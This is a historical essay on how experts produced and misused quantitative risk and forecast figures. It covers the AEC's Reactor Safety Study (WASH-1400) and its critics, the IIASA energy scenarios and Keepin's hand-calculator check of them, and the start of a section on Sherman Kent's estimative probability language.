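The difficulty went back to 1957, when Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear companies have to pay after an accident. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how bad an accident could be. WASH-740, a report by Brookhaven National Laboratory, estimated that the worst case could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. In that case, a reactor lost its cooling water, and the emergency cooling and the containment building both failed.

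Nobody could calculate how likely this was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), a history based on the AEC's archives, reports that the agency polled experts and gave a figure of around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability. According to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), some experts had refused to give a number because doing so would encourage the belief that one could be calculated. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the 3,400 deaths for years, and Dixy Lee Ray, who later chaired the AEC, called the report an "albatross around our necks".

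In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update. Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, warned that applying the same methods to larger reactors might give worse results, but a committee member expected newer safety systems to improve the results. Pittman was right, as the estimated worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC looked for a probability that would put that figure in context.

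The Planning Research Corporation used the small amount of operating data available to estimate that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two a year. A second estimate, which combined judgement, failure data and system diagrams, put the probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. That range runs from one accident in 100 million years to one in a period about 700,000 times the age of the universe.

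The highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of 20 trillion, although they were for the same kind of machine. A short operating record can't rule out a fairly high accident rate, so an estimate based on it will stay fairly high. Multiplying many small failure probabilities can produce a figure as low as anyone likes, if the failures are assumed to be independent. Bartel writes that the AEC traced much of the error to that assumption. The regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

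Until 1966 the AEC could defend reactor safety without a probability by arguing that the containment building would hold in any accident, so that even the worst one would harm nobody outside. That year, reviewers of two large new reactors realised that a melted core might break through. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that the nuclear establishment then had to argue that a severe accident was possible but too improbable to worry about.

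Reactor makers were already supplying suitably low failure estimates. When the AEC asked how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed, General Electric answered about once in 400 trillion attempts. The AEC's staff thought once in 1,000 was reasonable, and experts in three countries gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities". A single defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor, which showed that its backups were not independent of each other.

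### How fault trees and event trees work

By then engineers had a better way to organise such calculations. Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as "no emergency cooling water reaches the core", and works backwards to its possible causes. Causes that must all occur meet at an "and" gate, where the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. Causes that are each enough on their own meet at an "or" gate, where the analyst adds their probabilities, a good approximation when the probabilities are small. An event tree runs forwards from one starting event, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works.

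Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which could cool the core, and one electricity supply that runs both. Each pump fails one time in 100 and the supply fails one time in 10,000. Both pumps then fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Adding the chance that the supply fails gives a two in 10,000 chance of losing all emergency cooling. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core melts whenever the emergency cooling then fails, the event tree gives one melted core in 5 million reactor-years.

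This result assumes that the pumps fail for unrelated reasons. But the same crew may service both pumps, and do it badly. Suppose one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables the other pump too. Both pumps then fail together about 11 times in 10,000, and the core melts about once in 850,000 reactor-years, nearly six times as often as before. A third identical pump would help very little. If failures were unrelated, it would cut the chance of losing every pump to one in a million, but a shared cause would still disable all three about one time in 1,000.

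Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is hard to estimate because the analyst first has to think of the shared cause, which doesn't appear in data on single pumps.

### What the commissioners wanted

By 1971, several people were asking the AEC for a new study. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska had asked to see the unpublished update, and the AEC refused but promised him a new report. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know why the AEC left the worst accidents out of its environmental impact statements. The AEC justified this by its judgement that their probability was about 10⁻⁸. In January 1972, at public hearings on emergency cooling, opponents accused the AEC of silencing a staff witness who disagreed with it.

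The AEC decided that an outsider should lead the study, and in March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered. Rasmussen warned him that the final result would lack precision. The original plan was for a few staff members and about $200,000, but the project eventually employed nearly 60 experts and cost about $3 million.

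Wellock reconstructs the commissioners' motives partly from a notebook kept by Tom Murley, a staff member assigned to help Rasmussen. The general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, thought the study would "bury" WASH-740. James Schlesinger, the chairman, was optimistic that it would show existing designs were more cautious than necessary. Saul Levine, the AEC official who managed the work under Rasmussen, hoped instead that the method could help regulators settle technical disputes, such as the one over emergency shutdown.

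James Ramey, perhaps the most influential commissioner and a passionate supporter of nuclear power, remembered the failed estimates of the 1960s. He didn't want Rasmussen to study the consequences of accidents until he had convincing probabilities. The nuclear industry had similar concerns and asked why anyone should study consequences if accidents were so improbable. The commission at first agreed to limit the study of consequences. In January 1973 Ray objected that anyone could combine Rasmussen's probabilities with the death estimates in WASH-740. Ramey replied, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it."

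This argument was about which question the study should address, and Ramey could have won it without changing any figures. His position weakened because Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, was preparing to sue for the 1965 update, and the AEC concluded that it would have to release the document. The update's estimate of 45,000 deaths would soon be in the headlines anyway, so a study that also gave the probability of such an accident began to look useful.

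Rasmussen settled the matter at a meeting at the end of May 1973, when he gave a rough estimate of one in a million for a melted core with serious health consequences. He said that a worst case of 1,400 early deaths would happen once in 10 billion years. Ramey consented. Wellock describes the estimate as based more on judgement than on method, since Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then. Rasmussen had based it on the chance that the reactor vessel would fail.

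The figure was also familiar. In 1950 an AEC advisory committee had said that its worries would disappear if someone could show that the chance of a reactor disaster was one in a million. The experts polled for WASH-740 gave about the same number, and the AEC's staff later adopted it as an informal safety goal. None of these figures came from a completed calculation, and their agreement was not evidence that any was right.

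### One in a million, or one in 17,000

The AEC began to rely on the study long before it was finished. In September 1973 Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. The AEC also added a sentence to its environmental impact statements saying that the study would address the probability of the worst accidents.

The draft, released in August 1974, gave an overall accident probability of one in 17,000 per reactor-year. The table compares this with the two earlier estimates, assuming a fleet of 1,000 reactors and a constant accident rate.

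| Estimate per reactor-year | Accidents among 1,000 reactors | Chance of at least one in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (Rasmussen, May 1973) | One in 1,000 years | 4% |
| 1 in 17,000 (draft, August 1974) | One in 17 years | 90% |
| 1 in 500 (Planning Research, 1960s) | Two a year | Almost certain |

The first two rows describe slightly different events. Rasmussen's early figure was for a melted core with serious effects on health, while the draft's was for accidents overall, most of which, according to the draft, would do little harm outside the plant. The real gap is therefore smaller than the factor of 59 suggests. But the result surprised even Rasmussen. Most of the risk came from small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures, and very little came from the burst vessel he had based his guess on.

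The AEC's commissioners had wanted a low number, but the team published a much higher accident rate than the commissioners had been led to expect. This is good evidence that the AEC's hopes did not determine the calculation. In reviewing the draft, the AEC's own regulatory staff judged the estimated frequency of core melting to be "substantially higher than reality", though they agreed that the overall risk was very low (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974).

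The same review also listed errors in the other direction. It called the treatment of earthquakes too shallow to justify the conclusions. The study reported the median of each probability distribution, although the mean was about twice as high. (A few very high possible values raise the mean but not the median.) The study also stated how uncertain its risk results were without showing a calculation, and applied the results from two plants to 100. The staff added that such an analysis was only as good as the imagination of the people who listed the accidents.

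### The executive summary

While the commissioners were still arguing about scope, Ramey had added a section comparing nuclear risks with those of cars, aeroplanes and lifts. This section became the executive summary of the final report, published in October 1975. By then Congress had abolished the AEC because its jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power conflicted, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over regulation.

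The summary's graphs compared the risks of 100 nuclear plants with those of other human activities and natural disasters. The NRC's press release said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that a person living near one had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. Journalists compared the risk to that of a meteor hitting a city. Ray had told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice at poker.

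These comparisons set a measured risk beside an estimated one. Statisticians know the risk of flying because they can count the crashes, but no commercial reactor core had melted, and the reactor figure was calculated from thousands of estimated failure rates. If the true risk were 100 times higher than the study's estimate, nuclear plants would still be 100 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other activities, but nobody knew whether the error was larger than that.

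The choice of harm also affected the comparison. The study was the first to systematically calculate delayed cancers, thyroid damage, genetic defects and contaminated land, and its main text included these results. But its most prominent findings concerned early deaths.

The summary also had practical uses. The AEC had told the Joint Committee in 1972 that the study would help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act. Morris Udall, chair of the House committee that oversaw the NRC, objected to how the report's supporters had used it in that debate. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, he described the message as "relax, all is well". In 1977 Udall asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC's chairman offered a technical review of the whole study instead.

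### The Lewis review

Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, led a panel of seven that included critics and supporters of the study. In his covering letter he wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence the panel. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the combination of fault trees and event trees as sound and recommended that the NRC use it much more. The panel could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but was certain that the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty. The study put its possible error at a factor of five either way, which the panel thought was too small.

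In one calculation, the study team derived a precise figure from almost no knowledge. It needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, the probability that all three would fail was 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻¹². If one failure in 100 had a cause that disabled all three rods, the probability was 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the square root of their product, which is 10⁻⁹.

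Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurd, since nobody believed that the rods were fully independent, and nothing showed that the truth lay midway between the lower and upper bounds. An ordinary average of the same two figures is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times the study's answer. The panel would have preferred the team to give a range narrow enough to be useful.

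The study team made another questionable estimate after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, and the operators lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves, the last four after five and a half hours. The reactor would have been in much greater danger if those four had failed earlier. To estimate the chance of this, the team assumed that such valves fail at random after an average of five and a half hours, the only failure time anyone had observed. This model gives a 63% probability (1 − e⁻¹) of an earlier failure.

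In fact the valves had stopped because they had opened so often that they used up their shared air supply. The panel pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just travelled 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next one.

The panel accepted judgement that was based on experience. It noted that racetrack odds are subjective probabilities and are remarkably accurate, because people who bet on horses see a lot of races. It also accepted the engineers' estimates for individual steps, where they had similar experience. It singled out the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel as a case where relying on judgement was dangerous, because nobody had any experience of it. Rasmussen had based his May 1973 estimate on that event.

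Where data were poor, Lewis and colleagues recommended using the method to map how accidents could unfold, and stating the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable". One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, went further. He doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melting in something as complicated as a reactor was well below the limit set by experience.

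### The NRC withdraws its endorsement

The NRC's staff had trouble agreeing on what the review meant. At a meeting that December, one official told the commissioners that people seemed to find in it the views they already held (NRC 1978, transcript). Commissioner John Ahearne understood Lewis to have said that the study's numbers were too uncertain to be used at all, even to compare one accident with another. Many of the staff disagreed. Ahearne also did not accept that the complaint about the executive summary was a matter of tone, since Lewis had said plainly that the summary did not summarise the report.

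On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress a new policy statement (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. The agency still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the figures, with care, to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a decision. They had to attach the Lewis review to any copy of the study they sent out.

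Newspapers reported that the government had disowned its own safety study. Four days later Commissioner Gilinsky (1979), in a memorandum titled *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, urged the NRC to publish a short explanation of its basis for licensing reactors, which he said it should have done long before. John Taylor of Westinghouse, which built reactors, said in the television discussion that the industry's safety depended on detailed engineering standards and backup systems. Those standards were older than the study, and companies had not relaxed them because of it. But the study had become the public's best-known reason to think reactors were safe.

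The industry also defended the numbers. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, issued by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12 and could have understated it by a factor of four at most. The industry had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but in 1974 the AEC's regulatory staff had also thought the estimated rate of core melting too high. In 1990 a new NRC study of five plants, which published full uncertainty ranges, found them safer than WASH-1400 had. By then the NRC and the industry had used the original study to correct weaknesses in the plants, so the 1990 result only partly supports the industry's view of the 1975 figures.

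The industry's report criticized the study's treatment of uncertainty more harshly than its conclusion about the risk suggests, estimating that the error bars were 13 times too small. An overestimate of the risk would have been good news for the industry, but it would not have justified the executive summary's confidence.

On 26 February 1979, in *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie*, the NRC chairman told a House subcommittee that about 440 reactor-years of commercial operation supported the agency's approach. That accident-free record was weak evidence against even the worst estimate, the 1960s rate of one accident in 500 reactor-years, because at that rate the chance of no accident in 440 reactor-years was still 41%. At the study's rate of one in 17,000, it was 97%.

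### Three Mile Island and the search for weak points

On 28 March 1979 a pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped. The operators misread what was happening and shut down pumps that the core needed, and part of the core melted. Little radiation reached the public.

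Before the Three Mile Island accident, regulators had long concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. WASH-1400 had ranked small losses of coolant and human error as more important, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this. The study had not predicted the exact sequence of events, as it had analysed a different make of reactor and its fault trees did not include operators turning off the pumps because they misread a meter. But regulators who acted on its ranking would have been studying the right kind of accident, a small loss of coolant made worse by human error.

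A ranking needs less accuracy than a total. In the example with two pumps, the shared cause accounts for about 85% of emergency cooling failures. If pipes break ten times as often as the analyst assumed, the core melts ten times as often, and anyone who reassured the public with the original figure was badly wrong. But the shared cause still accounts for about 85% of the cooling failures, so an engineer would still know to have different crews service the pumps. Rankings can also be wrong, because an error in a single branch, such as the one for the control rods, changes its place relative to the others. A ranking also leaves out any cause missing from the tree, such as a fire or an earthquake.

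The method had found weak points before the accident at Three Mile Island. The largest contributor to core melting in one of the two plants was a problem with a check valve, and by 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the reactors that had it. After the accident, official inquiries called for more risk assessment. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the agency's website, argues that the method did better once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies. In 1988 the NRC issued a rule on plants losing all electric power, another danger that WASH-1400 had identified.

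Analysts also began to apply the method to accidents that had nearly happened, which gave them failures nobody had thought to put in a tree. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 NRC report whose analysts screened 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979. They found 169 events that could have been steps towards severe core damage and judged 52 of them significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second.

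The older use of the method continued. In 1981 the nuclear industry started its own research programme on severe accidents, partly to head off new regulations. By 1984 the industry had concluded that such accidents were extremely improbable and that their risk to the public was much smaller than the levels in the NRC's interim safety goals.

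## The IIASA energy study: when a model returns its assumptions

While Norman Rasmussen's team was estimating how often a reactor would fail, scientists at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), outside Vienna, were working out how many reactors the world would need. IIASA was supported by seventeen national organisations from both sides of the Cold War. It applied systems analysis, the method RAND had used to compare bombers, to problems that crossed borders.

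Energy was the subject of IIASA's first major study. Work began in June 1973, and more than 140 scientists from about 20 countries took part over the next seven years. Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, put the effort at more than 225 person-years and the research budget at $6.5 million, a figure he considered conservative. Wynne (1983), in *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies*, put the cost at about $10 million. Wolf Häfele, who led the study, came from the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Center in West Germany.

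The team published its results in 1981 as *Energy in a Finite World*, in an 850-page technical volume, a shorter book and a 60-page summary. It wanted to give policy makers "the information they need to make strategic choices". It concluded that the world could supply enough energy for 8 billion people in 2030, but only by burning far more coal, tar sands and oil shale and building nuclear plants very quickly. Nuclear power would provide about 23% of the world's energy in both main scenarios. Keepin calculated that this would require finishing a large reactor every four to six days for 50 years.

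The study had many funders rather than a single client like the US Air Force or the Atomic Energy Commission. McDonald (1981), in the executive summary of *Energy in a Finite World*, names the national member organisations as the main funders. Significant extra money came from the United Nations Environment Programme, the Volkswagen Foundation, West Germany's research ministry and the Austrian National Bank. Keepin counted 34 bodies that supported or cooperated with the study, including the Karlsruhe centre, the International Atomic Energy Agency, Britain's National Coal Board and the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body.

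### Three models and a loop

The team divided the world into seven regions. For each region it wrote a High scenario with faster economic growth and a Low scenario with slower growth, both running from 1980 to 2030. It used three computer models to fill in the figures.

MEDEE-2 estimated how much energy people would need, from assumptions about population, economic growth, the size of homes and how far people travelled. MESSAGE then found the cheapest combination of fuels and power stations that could meet that demand, within limits on how quickly each could grow. IMPACT calculated how much investment, labour, land and water the combination would require.

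A widely published diagram linked the three models in a loop. If IMPACT showed that the new power stations would strain the economy, the analysts would change their assumption about economic growth, recalculate demand with MEDEE-2, and repeat the process until the figures agreed. A loop like this can correct a bad starting guess, so readers had reason to trust its results more than the initial guesses.

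The team never ran the full loop. They wrote in the technical volume that the link from IMPACT back to MEDEE-2 existed only "in theory". Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, explained that the energy sector is so small beside the whole economy, like a rabbit beside an elephant, that its effect on growth was too hard to pin down. They said they had never claimed that the loop was formally closed, although the team had written in its model documentation that IMPACT closed it.

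MEDEE-2 and MESSAGE did exchange results, but the analysts made the adjustments by hand, and the two examples they described were modest. In one, they raised the share of gas in fossil-fuel heating from 60% to 70% by 2030. The exchange did not cover the costs of each technology, the size of fuel reserves or the limits on growth.

Wynne distinguished iteration from re-running. In iteration, a written rule turns each result into the next input, so anyone can repeat the process. In re-running, the analysts change the inputs until they judge the result satisfactory. He concluded that IIASA's team had re-run its models. Häfele and Rogner considered the informal judgement a virtue. Schrattenholzer, who had helped to write the scenarios, also defended it in *Experience with the Operation of an Energy Model Set* (1984), arguing that frequent checks by hand made it easier to see why a result came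 out as it did.

### Keepin's calculator

IIASA had brought Bill Keepin in to simplify the models. He began to wonder how much they contributed, so he took the demand for energy as given and used a hand calculator to try to reproduce the supply projections from the input assumptions.

Coal was the simplest case. For the region that included Western Europe, Japan and Australia, the High scenario's inputs limited mining to 550 gigawatt-years in 1980 and 1,000 in 2030, and imports to 80 in 1980 and 1,560 in 2030. (A gigawatt-year is the energy that a one-gigawatt source delivers in a year.) Keepin assumed that the region would mine and import as much as these limits allowed, for a total of 630 gigawatt-years in 1980 and 2,560 in 2030. His figures almost perfectly matched MESSAGE's.

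Electricity needed one more step. The inputs gave a cost for each source per kilowatt-year:

| Source | Cost per kilowatt-year (1975 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Hydroelectric | 85 |
| Conventional (light-water) reactor | 136 |
| Fast breeder reactor | 143 |
| Coal | 152 to 154 |

A fast breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, so it needs very little fresh uranium. Keepin took as much hydroelectric power as the limits allowed, then as much as possible from the next cheapest source, and so on until he had met the demand. His result matched the published High scenario until 2010 and the Low scenario for 35 years, then differed a little, mainly because MESSAGE added a penalty for leaving coal plants idle.

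A short formula limited how fast a region could build. In each period, the region could add at most a fixed multiple of the capacity it had added in the period before, plus a constant. An analyst who chose the multiple, the constant and a starting date had in effect already determined the curve for breeder reactors.

Keepin got similar results for oil, gas and uranium. He also tested parts of the scenarios for North America and for South Asia and Africa, but checked the remaining regions only briefly. The models' outputs had largely reproduced the analysts' assumptions. Critics have made the same complaint about a model of AI timelines.

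Schrattenholzer's account helps to explain why. In the late 1970s many people doubted that the world could meet its demand for energy. The team therefore raised the limits on supply and lowered the projections of demand until they just overlapped, "leaving very little room for optimization". If a region needs every source it can get, cost hardly affects the model's results.

Häfele and Rogner replied that a problem looks easy once it has been solved. Before Keepin could add up the coal limits, coal experts had to estimate what Western Europe could mine, what Australia and South Africa could mine, and how much coal the world's ports and ships could carry. This is a fair defence of the work behind the inputs, but it also means the projections were only as good as those estimates. Keepin found little evidence for the estimates in the technical volume, where the team called some of them "guesstimates".

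### A 2% advantage

Keepin then looked at why breeders had such a large role. Conventional reactors were cheaper at first, at $136 against $143 for breeders. The IIASA team assumed that the region's cheap uranium would run out by 2005, raising the price from $66 to $110 a kilogram and the cost of electricity from conventional reactors to $146. That made breeders cheaper by $3, or about 2%, and from then on MESSAGE built them as fast as the limits allowed.

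A small change in price can completely change the mix of reactors in a model that minimises cost. Suppose a country needs 100 units of electricity, which it can get from breeder reactors at $143 a unit or conventional reactors at $146. The model will buy all 100 from breeders, for $14,300. If the price of breeders rises by $4, it will buy all 100 from conventional reactors, for $14,600, which is about 2% more.

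Now suppose that the analyst also limits how much each kind of reactor can supply.

| Limit on each kind of reactor | Units from breeders at $143 | Units from breeders at $147 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 75 units | 75 | 25 |
| 55 units | 55 | 45 |

With a limit of 55, the mix barely changes when the price does, but only because of the limits, so an analyst could easily mistake this stability for robustness. If the limits were loose, the result would instead depend on tiny differences in price. Häfele and Rogner agreed that such programs are "flip-flop in nature" and that reality mostly is not. Electricity companies face different prices and seldom rely on a single source. The program's result also doesn't show that two opposite policies would cost nearly the same, which a minister would want to know because it leaves room to choose on grounds such as safety or waste.

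The introduction of breeders also depended on a guess about how much uranium was cheap. In the Low scenario for Latin America, the team had put only 1.6% of the region's uranium in the cheap category. Keepin calculated that if the share were 8.7%, no breeders would appear before 2030. In the Low scenario for South Asia and much of Africa, breeders spread from 2005 even though cheap uranium was still plentiful in 2030. He traced this to undocumented reductions in the cost of coal power that the team had entered in the computer files. These reductions apparently slowed the building of conventional reactors and left a gap that breeders filled.

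In his most dramatic test, Keepin raised the cost of nuclear power in North America by 16% in the Low scenario. He reported that nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030 then fell from 77% to zero, while coal's share rose from 8% to 85%. He said he had also raised the limit on coal mining by 7% to make room for the increase.

Häfele and Rogner found a serious flaw in this. The 7% was an increase in the total over 50 years, and by 2030 Keepin's version needed a limit almost 40% higher. When they reran MESSAGE with the higher nuclear cost and a true 7% increase, the results still included nuclear power, but it fell from 491 gigawatts to 160 in 2030, and breeders fell from 301 to 37. Keepin had exaggerated, but a 16% rise in cost still removed two-thirds of the nuclear power. Such a rise was plausible, since by 1982 the real costs of both coal and nuclear electricity had more than doubled,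 and the cost of building nuclear plants was rising faster in most countries.

The team had published a sensitivity analysis in which it doubled the cost of all electricity at once and found that demand fell by 8%. Doubling every price does not change which source is cheapest, so this test could not have revealed a flip from one source to another. IIASA researchers had already found the problem in an early version of the supply model, reporting in 1975 that one technology's share of supply could range from nothing to more than 70%, depending on the costs they assumed. The team did not cite that work in its later reports.

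### What everybody knew

Some of Keepin's colleagues told him that everyone in the field already knew what he had discovered. Brian Wynne, who was also at IIASA, checked this against what the team had published about its models and what other experts believed about them. The published descriptions contradicted the claim, and Keepin's results surprised some of the experts.

Wynne blames a combination of three factors. Policy makers want knowledge that looks certain. Modelling the world's energy requires many informal judgements, which disappear from view once they are numbers in a computer file. And systems analysis crosses so many fields that it has no close community of specialists to check it. In an ordinary science, colleagues know informally how people get their results and can restrain exaggerated claims without public scandal.

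IIASA arranged for an international group of energy experts to review the study before publication, but reviewers need the inputs to find a problem like this one. Dennis Meadows, who criticised the models in 1981, did not have the detailed documentation that Keepin later used.

Wynne also argues that the team relied on two incompatible kinds of authority. Scientists can ask the public to trust a calculation, which obliges them to show every step so that anyone can check it, or to trust their judgement, which they must have earned through long training and a good record. In his view, the IIASA team wanted the benefits of both without the obligations of either. *The institutional context of science, models, and policy* (Wynne, 1984) describes such models more as symbols that help to gain authority than as objective technical tools.

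He complained that a formal model is supposed to correct the biases in its inputs, but this one reproduced them in its results. He did not accuse the team of dishonesty, and he thought its biases were as legitimate as anybody else's.

IIASA's membership probably strengthened the pressure to use numbers. Häfele and Rogner describe it as a place where East, West, North and South deal with problems mostly on a factual basis, leaving aside the perceptions of any one society. Theodore Porter's account of quantification would predict this, since Soviet and American scientists could agree more easily on a table of coal reserves than on a political judgement. But the study still made political assumptions. McDonald lists a high degree of international cooperation among them, along with the assumption that social and political factors outside the analysis would not severely limit energy supplies,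 which was a lot to assume for nuclear power after Three Mile Island.

### IIASA's replies

McDonald had written in 1981 that the scenarios were "in no sense" attempts at prediction. Häfele and Rogner developed the point, writing that physicists use models to predict and economists use them to project trends a few years ahead. IIASA used its models to keep several possible futures consistent, so that, for example, the oil one region imported was oil another region could export. Such a model is supposed to respect the limits its users set, so finding those limits in its output is not a fault.

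This answers much of Keepin's first criticism, but the team went beyond bookkeeping. It drew conclusions from the scenarios that Häfele called "robust", such as the nuclear share of 23%, and wrote that they "allow for no escape". Schrattenholzer later recalled, in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1993), that the designers had intended a 50% chance that energy demand would fall between Low and High. A range with a stated probability is a forecast, so calibration is the right test for it.

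Häfele and Rogner also objected that Keepin had judged the whole study by one of its parts. They argued that the case for breeders rested on the study of resources, which had shown that the world's uranium could not fuel conventional reactors much beyond 2020 or 2030, and that the small price difference in the model reflected this. Keepin had said that he was not criticising the whole programme, and he praised how it had gathered data from every part of the world. Many of the scientists had nothing to do with the scenarios, and some strongly disagreed with them. But the scenarios took up 300 pages of the technical volume and half of the executive summary, so a busy official would mostly have read about them.

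If the case for breeders came from the study of uranium, the team could have presented it that way. Readers could then have argued about the real uncertainty, which was how much uranium there was.

Schrattenholzer pointed out in 1984 that no critic had offered a comparable alternative to the scenarios. The reply has force, because a critic who only finds faults leaves the policy maker with nothing to use, and IIASA's team had produced the first picture of long-term energy supply and demand that covered the whole world without gaps. In the foreword to the shorter book, Anderer, McDonald and Nakicenovic's *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), IIASA's chairman and director challenged critics to work out their own views under the same rule that everything must add up. Schrattenholzer later named one notable exception, a book by Goldemberg and colleagues. They described a world that used energy much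 more carefully, and actual demand in 1990 had already passed their figure for 2020. But they had described a future they thought desirable, and he did not think they meant it as a likely one.

By 1992 the Low scenario had done well on total energy use and was close to other forecasters' latest projections for 2020. The High scenario was clearly too high. The worst error was in nuclear power, which even the Low scenario put at least three times higher for 2020 than the median 1992 projection. There had been a warning in another part of the IIASA study, which compared how quickly new fuels had replaced old ones and suggested that nuclear power's early growth was faster than anything seen before.

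### The sponsors

The study had close ties to the nuclear industry. The staff list in the shorter book includes eight people from Karlsruhe, among them Häfele, and others from the reactor builders Siemens and General Electric. *Second Status Report of the IIASA Project on Energy Systems 1975* (Häfele, 1976) describes consulting work on nuclear energy for Sweden and Austria, and Karlsruhe's part in a group that compared breeder designs. IIASA (1980) also published a report on Latin America under an agreement with Karlsruhe. The study's error on nuclear power was in the direction these bodies would have liked.

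Keepin mentions an earlier case of much clearer bias. A 1966 study claimed that breeder reactors would be cheaper than conventional ones, and its results helped to justify spending 96 million marks of public money on two prototypes. A later investigation found that someone had tuned some of the input data to favour that conclusion. Neither Keepin nor Wynne reported anything like this at IIASA or showed that a sponsor had asked for a particular result.

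Several facts count against explaining the study's results simply by the influence of its funders and staff. Most of the money came from national organisations on both sides of the Cold War, which had different interests. The staff included people from coal and oil companies and, briefly, Amory Lovins of Friends of the Earth, who later published a critique of the study. Coal use grew up to fivefold in the scenarios, which would have suited the coal industry as much as the breeder reactors suited Karlsruhe. IIASA also published Keepin's and Wynne's attacks on the study, its best known, as working papers.

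The team's background could have influenced the figures without any pressure from a sponsor. A nuclear engineer who expects uranium to run short will probably choose a low figure for cheap uranium, and MESSAGE will then produce a scenario with many breeders. The same engineer might have chosen the same figure if a solar energy company had paid for the work. The experiment with forensic psychologists separated the client's influence from the experts' backgrounds by assigning the experts to a side. At IIASA the closest equivalent would have been a second team, with different backgrounds and funders, choosing its own limits and costs for the same models. Schrattenholzer complained that no critic had produced comparable scenarios, and without them nobody could say how much of the nuclear share came from the people who chose the inputs.

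## Intelligence forecasting: accurate numbers that clients did not use

The reactor study and the IIASA scenarios gave more precise numbers than their evidence could support. American intelligence analysts were mostly less precise than their evidence allowed when they wrote about likelihood. They gave counts of Soviet missiles, including the inflated ones behind the missile gap, but described the chance of an event in words. Decades later, a government research agency found a way to get accurate probabilities for such events, but the intelligence agencies barely used them.

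### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates told senior officials that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to approve the wording, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days after the estimate, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

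Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20%, another 80%, and the rest fell in between. They had agreed on the sentence without agreeing on how likely an attack was. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered how many of the others had the same problem.

He and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, drew up a table to fix the meaning of such phrases. Their first version had eleven grades, but the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions, so they cut it to five.

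| Phrase | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

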